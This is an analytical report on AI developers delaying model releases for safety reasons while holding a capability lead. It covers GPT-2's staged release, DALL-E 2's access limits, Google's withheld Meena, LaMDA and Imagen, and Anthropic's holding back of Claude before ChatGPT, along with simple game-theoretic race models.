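# Delaying an AI release for safety while ahead of competitors

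## What a capability lead is and how to test whether a delay depended on one

Several times since 2019, a company has held back a finished or nearly finished large AI model because it thought a release would be unsafe. OpenAI did this with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and Google and Anthropic have done it since. In several of these cases, no competitor had a comparable model on the market. A company that far ahead can be cautious when a company in a close race may not be able to, and it is often unclear how cautious the company would have been without its lead.

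### From training to release

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, from which it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but it doesn't follow instructions reliably and hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous ones. In post-training, developers teach it to do both, e.g. by rewarding answers that people rate highly and penalising answers that they rate badly.

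Post-training has no natural end point. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Part of the testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave (for example, deceive its user or explain how to build a weapon) so that the developer finds faults before the public does. If a fault is serious, the developer trains the model further and repeats some of the tests, since a repair can spoil something else. Developers also need to test filters outside the model that block harmful requests. Even good results leave doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use.

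"Finished training" can mean that a model has completed pre-training, completed post-training, or passed its tests, and these stages may be months apart. A release delay is the time between when the developer could have released the model and when it did. Suppose a company completes pre-training at the end of January, normally needs three months for post-training and tests, and releases the model at the end of September. The release delay is about five months, although a newspaper could accurately report that the model had existed for eight months before its release.

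Release also comes in degrees. In a staged release, the developer releases the model in steps, by model size or user group, and pauses between steps to see what happens. In a restricted release, only selected organisations get the model. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, is the most drastic form because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

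A company may still use a model internally while delaying its public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If such a model speeds up the company's own research, delaying its release need not slow the company much.

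### Ahead of what

A capability lead is the number of months between when one developer has a model and when the first rival has a comparable one. Its length depends on which rival models count.

The easier comparison is with models that rivals have released. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model ranks first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led other public models on this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

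Estimates of a capability lead depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models. The open models trail by roughly 8 to 10 months on tests with unpublished questions, but by only 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, possibly because published questions end up in training data and inflate the scores.

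A lead over rivals' internal models is much harder to establish. Suppose a developer finishes a model in June that is a year ahead of every product on the market, while a competitor is in the last weeks of testing an equally good one. The developer's lead over public models looks like a year, but it has no lead over internal models and may not know this until July. Outsiders seldom get to examine internal models directly. In early 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could redact what they had shared or withdraw without any public notice. Although METR was the group best placed to rank the four developers, it tried not to invite comparisons between them and published no ranking.

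### A lead as permission and a lead as the reason

A lead can affect a delay in two ways. It may allow a developer to wait for some other reason, such as a fault in the model. Or the lead may itself be the reason, if the developer fears that releasing a model well ahead of its rivals' would push them to race. OpenAI later called this concern "acceleration risk".

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the first idea into a small mathematical model. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability *minus* safety wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A further number, enmity, says how much a team minds losing: at 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is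 as bad to it as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team settles on

safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. At that level the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 buys a safety level of 0.3, which is to say a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.3, the same lead pays for complete safety. The winner in this model takes everything, once and for all, which exaggerates what is at stake in most product releases. A company that loses the top place on an index can win it back in the spring.

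In a second model, a large lead is not enough to justify a pause if the leader expects no restraint from its rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause development (not release) at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The leader may pause and let the follower catch up if both will then keep to a safe pace. If the follower will race regardless, pausing can leave the leader worse off. In one numerical example, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once, a difference of about 1.5%. The leader gains by slowing down alone only when the danger is high enough.

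Some behavioural evidence supports the second role of a lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants choosing between safe and unsafe development were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the fear that a striking release makes lagging competitors careless, although participants in a simplified game are very different from an AI company's board. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this as a downside of success in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the leading company can pull others towards better safety practices with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

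A lead can permit a delay or be the reason for it, and these roles are hard to distinguish afterwards because a rival's release can end the delay in both cases. If the lead permitted the delay, the developer may release under pressure even though the original fault may remain. If the developer was waiting because it was ahead and didn't want to start a race, the rival's release removes that reason. A delay that continues after a rival has released something comparable probably didn't depend on the lead in either way.

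### What a delay is for

Developers who hold a model back for safety pursue one or more of three aims, and a competitor affects each differently.

The most familiar aim of a delay is to repair the model. The developer has found a fault, or has not tested enough to rule one out, and needs time to fix it or finish testing. It can tell when this work is done, and a rival's release does not fix the fault.

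A company may delay a release to give people outside it time to prepare. If a model is good at finding security holes in software, for example, the owners of that software may want to fix them before everyone has the model. Competitors matter a great deal to this kind of delay, because the time to prepare runs out as soon as anyone releases a comparable system. Complete secrecy also makes the delay less useful, since people can hardly prepare for a model they have not heard of.

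The third aim is to avoid starting a race, or at least to delay it. This aim requires a lead by definition, and it has no obvious end point because a developer can't learn from a test result that a release would no longer provoke a race.

### An illustration with numbers

How much delay a lead allows depends on three quantities. The figures here are invented for illustration, and time is counted from the day the leader could release its model.

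- *L* is the number of months until a rival would arrive with a comparable model on its own.
- *D* is the length of the release delay.
- *c* is the imitation time, the months a rival needs to match the model once it is public.

Imitation can be quicker than independent work because a release shows rivals that a capability is achievable and lets them study the product. It may also allow distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

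The rival arrives either on its own, in month *L*, or by imitation, in month *D* + *c*, whichever comes first. The leader releases in month *D*. Subtracting *D* from both dates gives the time the leader then has the market to itself: the smaller of *L* − *D* and *c*. With *L* = 12 and *c* = 4:

| Delay (*D*) | Rival arrives in month | Leader's months alone after release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
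| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 13 | 12 | none; the rival is first by a month |

With a delay of up to eight months, the leader earns its income later but still has the same four months alone on the market. A longer delay shortens that period, and if the delay exceeds twelve months, the leader loses first place.

The table also shows how far a delay can serve the aim of not starting a race. With no delay, two developers have such a model on the market in month 4. An eight-month delay moves that date to month 12, but a longer one moves it no further, because the rival will release in month 12 regardless. A delay to repair a fault can still be useful after eight months. If the repair takes ten months, the last two months of work are as useful as the first two, and the leader has to decide whether they are worth losing half of its time alone on the market.

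*c* is hard to measure because the observed gap after release is the smaller of *L* − *D* and *c*. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. It also finds that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. A four-month gap may mean that the follower copied quickly, or that it was four months from finishing anyway. The difference matters to a developer weighing a delay, because withholding a model slows a follower that copies it but does little to slow one working from its own ideas. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out, in its own model of a race, that a follower erases a lead faster when it relies little on diffusion, i.e. on what spreads to it from the leader.

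Usually the leader does not know *L*. If it thinks 6 months and 18 months equally likely, the average is still 12, but a delay of eight months now risks losing first place, even though it would lose the leader nothing if *L* were 12. If *L* turns out to be 6, the rival releases two months before the leader does. If *L* turns out to be 18, the leader gets the same four months alone as before, because imitation caps that period. Since a longer *L* brings no gain to offset this risk, a developer that cares about being first will plan around the shortest plausible *L*, which here allows a delay of two months. Alternatively, it can keep a tested model ready and release it when the rival releases its own.

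Formal models differ on whether this kind of uncertainty makes a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it does. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one in two when no team knows any capability, including its own, and two in three when all capabilities are public. Public knowledge raises the risk because narrow leads are more common than wide ones, and a team that knows its lead is narrow cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find the reverse. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint then holds only if the lag is short enough. The results differ largely because the teams in the older model choose once and cannot react, whereas the two firms watch each other and can respond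 if one stops holding back. Companies that release several models a year are more like the two firms, which is a point in favour of openness about internal models.

### Five questions for each episode

The distinctions above lead to five questions about any claimed delay.

1. Was there a model fit to release? If post-training was unfinished, the company may simply have been at work. Sometimes there is no model at all: the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 concerned training, as the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) makes plain, so a release delay in the strict sense had not begun.

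2. Did the company give the safety reason at the time, or only later? Caution makes a flattering explanation for a product that was late, too expensive to run or not very good. A statement, policy or internal document from the period counts for more than a recollection from years afterwards, particularly if a competitor has since had a success with something similar.

3. What did the developer believe about its rivals? Its decision rested on its own estimate of *L*, however wrong. A company that thought itself a year ahead and was in fact three weeks ahead still acted on the year.

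4. What ended the delay? Completed safety work suggests that the delay followed its own timetable. A rival's release suggests that it lasted only as long as the lead did, and the state of the repairs on that day helps to show whether the lead had been permission or the reason.

5. What did waiting cost? Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Such a claim carries more weight where the company risked first place than where it merely collected the same income later. In the illustration, a delay of eight months shows some patience, and a delay of ten shows a willingness to pay for safety with half the time alone on the market.

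## GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and Google's unreleased models, 2019 to 2022

The earliest of these delays is also the best documented. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab, announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs, although a good result often took a few attempts. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam. AI researchers normally put a trained model online when they published a paper about it, but OpenAI released only the paper, some of the code and a much smaller version of the model.

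### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it released a second, larger version and began calling the procedure a "staged release".

| Date of release | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

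(OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI's stated purpose was to give people time to study the models and discuss their effects on society, so the delay was for preparation rather than to fix the models. GPT-2 had only been pre-trained, and OpenAI was not trying to teach it to refuse requests. Staff had been trying it out since at least December 2018. If the model was fit to release when OpenAI announced it, the full version was delayed by a little under nine months.

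Between release stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, built a program to detect GPT-2's output, and gave the two largest versions to outside partners under contract. Cornell University studied how easily the text deceived readers. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined whether terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested statistical methods of detecting the model's output.

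OpenAI reported the results in August and November, in two posts and a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. It wrote in August that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples beforehand, as a propagandist would. A later Cornell survey rated credibility out of 10 and gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI was more inclined to release it.

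The Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for any of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the lab had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, with very few false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million. OpenAI had, however, found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no working code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its evidence also covered a short period, since the 774-million-parameter version had been public for only eleven weeks.

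### Replications and the length of OpenAI's lead

OpenAI's February announcement conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so and allow more time for discussion. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews, reports that the lab's fear of being overtaken also affected the announcement. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled reading a Google blog post in January 2019 that mentioned "realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a similar model. Cameron and others concluded that competitors would soon be discussing the same capability, and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

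The first close equivalent to GPT-2 was Grover, a family of models that specialised in generating fake news, along with programs to detect it. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it in about two months, starting in April 2019 and publishing in late May. The team withheld the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after vetting them with little more than a web search for their names.

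In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a replication of the full GPT-2. Leahy estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that the project had taken 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of personal money. Google had donated most of the computing, which Leahy valued at about $43,000 in an interview with Shevlane. Leahy planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

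Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be poor. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Leahy's *Addendum* gives scores of 8.63 for GPT-2 and 109.47 for Leahy's model on one standard test, and 36.51 and 202.29 on another. Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix but decided not to release the model. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, had explained the risks of disinformation but hadn't quite persuaded him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, persuaded him by arguing that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that a habit of letting labs take their time could matter a great deal with later systems.

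Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a working copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters online on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two students had no previous experience of language modelling and that one training run used about $50,000 of cloud computing. The whole project used about $500,000 of free computing because they trained ten versions, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for under $10,000. On most tests the copy scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million version. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over the content and style of the text.

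OpenAI's lead over models that anyone could download lasted a little over six months. Its lead over what other groups had built was about three and a half months, if Grover counts as comparable. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, judging that it kept an equivalent model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

OpenAI's lead was shrinking while it withheld the full GPT-2 model. In the numerical illustration above, rivals begin to copy a model when it is released. They could begin copying GPT-2 in February, before the full release, because the paper described the method and the published code was, in Leahy's words, "basically 80% of what you need".

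Other developers extended that lead by choosing to withhold large models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published the full-size model. Hugging Face, a language software company, said it would not release a larger version until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought the fears were exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. The chip maker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters but published only the code, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad press.

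Google's cloud business, however, gave free computing to both Leahy and the Brown students, and the papers on Grover and CTRL also acknowledge its help. Gokaslan said the motive was commercial, because such projects advertised Google's chips at a time when it was harder to train a model like GPT-2 on Nvidia's. The competition that reduced OpenAI's lead therefore came partly from companies selling hardware, which didn't need to own a rival model.

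### What ended the GPT-2 delay, and what it cost

OpenAI kept the full model back for almost eleven weeks after the Brown students had released theirs. The delay outlasted OpenAI's lead, so by the test in the previous section it probably did not depend on that lead. But its purpose had changed by November, when OpenAI was defending the last stage as a way to give other developers a complete test case and could hardly have claimed to be keeping the capability from anyone. Cameron also admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release. Replication had influenced the earlier steps too. In May OpenAI justified releasing the 355-million-parameter version partly by saying that many others could already train an equivalent.

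OpenAI lost no sales from the delay, because it had no product based on GPT-2. It did lose goodwill among researchers, many of whom had to wait to study the large model. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought making researchers wait was itself dangerous, since Grover's best detectors were adapted from its generators. Cohen similarly complained that OpenAI was slowing work on defences more than it was slowing replication. Shevlane doubts that access always helps defenders more than attackers. A detector protects people only if websites pay to run it and readers care about the result, and later models may write text that no detector can distinguish from a person's.

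### Was it publicity?

Many researchers thought that OpenAI was advertising itself. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused the lab of using the danger as clickbait, Zeus News reported. The Next Web quoted another researcher, Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen results from the large model under embargo while no researcher he knew of had. Others mocked the size of the advance. One person tweeted that GPT-2 had improved on the previous record for predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points of perplexity. The figure was correct, since the score fell from 18.3 to 17.48, but it came from a test on which GPT-2 made a small gain. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, OpenAI reported a fall from 99 to 8.6.

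OpenAI replied that it was worried about text generators in general and could not be sure that this one was harmless. Clark argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. This fits what Cameron told Shevlane, that the lab withheld GPT-2 both because of possible misuse and as a symbolic break with normal practice. It also fits the timing, since OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 charter, months before it had GPT-2 to promote, that safety concerns would reduce its publishing.

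So OpenAI did want attention, mainly for an argument about how to publish AI research, but its fear of misuse was also genuine. The criticism of the press embargo still stands. Shevlane adds that a lab in this position can hardly avoid being accused of seeking attention, because a lab that calls its model dangerous in a new way is also claiming credit for something new.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had achieved little for GPT-2 because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might be useful as a precedent for later models. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20. Clark, who by then worked at Anthropic, looked back on the episode that year. In passages quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he maintained that well-founded forecasts of AI risks do come true, but admitted that the people who make them are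 bad at predicting the timing, scale and severity.

### DALL-E 2 and the end of its waiting list

After GPT-2, OpenAI changed how it released models. It ran its next language model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let developers use it over the internet, so that it could filter requests and close accounts. It did the same with DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The main fears were sexual and violent images and convincing fakes of real people. A few hundred people had access at first, and everyone else could join a waiting list.

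| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 with limited access |
| 23 May | Google describes Imagen and gives the public no access |
| 12 July | Midjourney, a small independent lab, opens its image generator to anyone |
| 20 July | OpenAI begins to invite a million people from the waiting list and to sell extra images |
| 22 August | The start-up Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion |
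| 28 September | OpenAI ends the waiting list |

OpenAI had lost its lead over public models by July, and it may never have had one over internal models, since Google's researchers reported in May that human judges preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's.

Stability AI had also planned to release its model in steps. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), it began with a version on its own servers, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Anyone with a good graphics card could then make pictures without OpenAI's filters or any others.

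When OpenAI ended the waiting list, it gave safety work as the reason and did not mention competitors. It said that experience with real users had allowed it to strengthen its filters against sexual and violent content and develop new ways of detecting misuse. The earlier timeline supports this account. OpenAI had been letting in more people since the spring, and it must have been preparing its invitation to a million users before Midjourney opened to the public, eight days before the invitation. But OpenAI had never published a standard that the filters had to meet, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they became good enough in late September or already were in June. The list also ended five weeks after Stable Diffusion was released, when it could no longer stop people from using such a tool and was sending customers elsewhere. More computing capacity could also have allowed OpenAI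 to end the list, which had limited demand on its hardware as well as the risk of misuse.

Competition probably hastened that last step, though the only evidence is the timing. OpenAI still kept its filters and never published DALL-E 2's weights, even though a rival's weights were freely available. It also had a commercial reason to withhold the weights.

The restriction lasted just under six months. Unlike GPT-2, DALL-E 2 needed safety work before a wide release, so part of that time was spent finishing the product and was not strictly a release delay. OpenAI gave its reasons from the start. There is no record of what it believed about its rivals, though it must have known about Imagen after 23 May. Waiting also hurt OpenAI commercially this time, because Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were winning users while people were still waiting for access to DALL-E 2.

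### Meena, LaMDA and Imagen

Google withheld more than OpenAI, giving the public almost no access to its models. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. Google said in a blog post, which Shevlane quotes, that it was still working on safety and bias and so would not offer a demonstration. It said it might release the model "in the coming months", but never did.

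In May 2021 Google presented a successor, LaMDA, at its annual developer conference, with a sample conversation in which the model spoke as the planet Pluto. Google called LaMDA early research and warned that language models can repeat biases, hateful language and false information. From August 2022 small groups of Americans could try it in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited it to a few narrow tasks. The Imagen paper attributed the decision not to release the model to concerns about misuse and about its training data, which came partly from an unfiltered collection of web images and included pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In November 2022 Google announced two small Imagen demonstrations for the same app.

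Google gave specific safety reasons at the time. These are hard to separate from concern for its reputation, because a chatbot that insults its users harms both them and the company. Google does seem to have worried about headlines. Gokaslan told Shevlane that when Google's cloud team gave the Brown students free computing, it asked them to release their model quietly, to avoid stories about Google handing out dangerous computing power. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked one of its researchers, Timnit Gebru, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected it wanted to suppress the subject. Cameron thought Google was trying to "bury this stuff", though that is a competitor's opinion.

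Google may also have held back its models to protect its search business. Advertising on search pages brought in more than half of its parent company's revenue in 2021, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for advertisements. Google did not give this reason, so it is an inference from the company's interests. Meena and LaMDA might have drawn people away from search, but Google was just as strict with Imagen, a picture generator that was unlikely to do so. Concerns about safety and reputation could explain the decisions on all three models.

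It is also doubtful whether Google had anything fit to release. Google said its models still had serious faults, so some of what looks like delay may have been time needed to finish them. Its caution also did not depend on being strictly ahead, since it withheld its chatbots after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and Imagen after Stable Diffusion came out. No chatbot was yet popular enough to threaten Google's main business, so it could wait without an obvious loss of income.

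Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on Meena and LaMDA, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. LaMDA was still not generally available when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, 34 months after Google announced Meena.

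## Anthropic's decision not to launch Claude in 2022

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic, like Google, had an unreleased chatbot, which it called Claude. Amodei and six colleagues had left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic a few months later. Some of them, including Jack Clark, had worked at OpenAI during the debate over withholding GPT-2. Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out but did not formally launch it until 14 March 2023.

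### How Anthropic has explained the decision

The earliest public explanation is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which appeared six days before Claude launched. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It had since begun to deploy Claude, now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. In the same passage, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up the field, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities.

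Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, places the decision in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude. Amodei feared the consequences of a release and chose to do more internal safety testing. He also wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. ChatGPT was released about three months later, which puts the decision around the end of August. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected the decision had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

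Tom Brown, another founder, gave a more complicated account on a podcast in August 2025. In the transcript, InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Brown recalls that Claude was running as a bot in Slack, an office messaging program, perhaps nine months before ChatGPT. He says Anthropic did not know whether it wanted to launch Claude as a product, or whether a launch would be good for the world. He adds that the company hadn't really thought through how it meant to do good, and that it lacked the computer systems to serve the public anyway.

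Amodei was more definite on another podcast, which Tech Newsday covered that February in *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). NDTV quotes him saying Anthropic held Claude back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", which would have left too little time to build such systems safely. He called the choice "very commercially expensive".

The accounts of when Claude was finished differ by about half a year, and the earliest date is nine months before ChatGPT, at the end of February 2022. They are fairly easy to reconcile, since Anthropic may well have had a first version running by the spring and a better one in the summer. Depending on which version one counts, the delay before the formal launch was about eleven months (from April 2022) or six and a half months (from the end of August).

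Anthropic's stated reasons have changed over time. In 2023 it listed safety research first among its reasons and also mentioned the gap between Claude and public models. By 2026 Amodei spoke almost entirely about fear of a race. Brown recalls more hesitation than decision, and this account deserves some weight because it flatters Anthropic least. All the accounts come from Anthropic or from journalists who spoke to it, and they all date from after ChatGPT's success. Still, Anthropic named the gap as a consideration within a year of training Claude, and Brown separately remembers doubts about how a launch would affect the world. Fear of a race probably played a part, but the accounts don't show how large a part.

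### Why the delay was bound to end

Anthropic's lead meant it could wait, since no competitor was yet winning the customers Claude might have had. If the company feared a race, the lead was also its reason for waiting. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes how some employees worried that once people had seen Claude, other labs would rush out their own chatbots with little testing.

ChatGPT's release removed this reason for waiting, regardless of how far the safety work had progressed. Amodei recalls Anthropic concluding that the race had started and "now we can release our model". None of the accounts mentions a fault that Anthropic had to fix first or a test that Claude had to pass.

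A weakness in this reasoning is that a race can speed up after it has started, and a second good chatbot adds to the pressure on everyone else. In the forum thread *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, one participant objected that a launch would accelerate an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's general answer, in *Core views*, was that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the best ones. This argument supports building strong models, but it supports selling them only if the company needs the revenue to build the next ones.

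### Was Anthropic ahead?

Anthropic was probably ahead of what the public could use, though perhaps not by much. In mid-2022 the strongest model on general sale was probably OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. AI21 Labs and Cohere also sold access to large models. In August Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in the United States, where it was poorly received. Unlike any of these, Claude was apparently a good general assistant that a person could simply talk to.

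Stanford University's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, from November 2022, allows a rough comparison of the underlying models. Of the 30 models it covered, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic came third, just behind one from Microsoft and Nvidia that was ten times as large. The Anthropic model may have been an earlier one than Claude, and the tests mostly measured tasks such as answering questions and summarising news, not conversation. But the result gives no sign that Anthropic was far ahead of what OpenAI was already selling. Claude's advantage more likely came from its training as an assistant.

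Anthropic had published its method for that training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in April 2022. The method rewarded the model for replies that people preferred, using a second model to predict their choices. OpenAI had described a very similar procedure earlier that year. Anthropic counts the technique as safety research, so its reluctance to publish work on capabilities did not apply. The method was therefore already public when Anthropic withheld Claude, and the decision mainly held back proof that people would want the resulting model.

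Anthropic's model was probably not ahead of its rivals' internal models. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, by August 2022, and Google had LaMDA. Amodei concedes that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". The delay could therefore work only as long as those companies also chose to wait, and they had not agreed to.

Amodei has compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each gains by going ahead. A player who holds back alone does worst. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses while its rival continues faces a similar risk.

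### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

The most detailed early report is Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a New York Times article from early 2023. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots early that year. In mid-November 2022, its executives instead told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that releasing an older model quickly would bring in useful feedback. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3, and OpenAI released it as ChatGPT 13 days after the executives' order. The article relies on anonymous sources and does not identify the rivals.

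In a February 2023 article quoted by Willison (2025), Forbes gave different reasons for ChatGPT's release. It reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialised products. OpenAI changed its mind in November because those products had not caught on inside the company, and because Stable Diffusion and similar tools had made AI suddenly popular.

According to Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a history of OpenAI, rumours spread inside the company in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and OpenAI then ordered its staff to launch one within weeks.

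OpenAI could easily have heard about Claude. The podcast's hosts, who work at the start-up investor Y Combinator, remember having Claude in their Slack before ChatGPT existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once run Y Combinator, and Anthropic's staff had many former colleagues at OpenAI.

OpenAI's executives reportedly feared a rival chatbot, and their staff had reportedly heard of Anthropic's. The claims that anyone at OpenAI saw a demonstration of Claude, or that ChatGPT would have come later without the rumours, are conjecture. In an online discussion of *Core views* in March 2023, one participant suggested that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about such a demonstration, but gave this only about a 30% chance. Another replied that OpenAI was responsible for its own launch, and that a model competitors hear about speeds up the field less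 than one released with great publicity.

Both points can be true. If the rumours did hasten ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had let enough people know about Claude to alarm a competitor, while still giving that competitor time to launch first. Complete secrecy would have been a better way to avoid a race. The rumours probably brought the release forward by a few months at most, since OpenAI already intended to release chatbots in early 2023.

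### Staff, servers and money

Anthropic also had practical reasons not to launch. It was a research company with about 50 employees and had not settled on what to sell. Brown spent most of the first year building the systems to train a model and obtaining the computing power for it. Nobody had finished the separate systems needed to serve large numbers of users.

If Claude had launched in 2022 and become a hit, it would have been hard for Anthropic to manage. ChatGPT had frequent outages even with Microsoft's support, and Khaleej Times estimated that it probably cost millions of dollars a week to run. At $2 million a week, Anthropic would have spent about $100 million in a year, more than a sixth of the $580 million it raised in April 2022.

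These obstacles resulted partly from the doubts about launching. Brown says that Anthropic put off building the serving systems because it was unsure whether it wanted to launch, and regards this as a mistake. Anthropic could not have launched at short notice in August because it lacked servers, but a company determined to sell Claude would have started on the serving systems in the spring.

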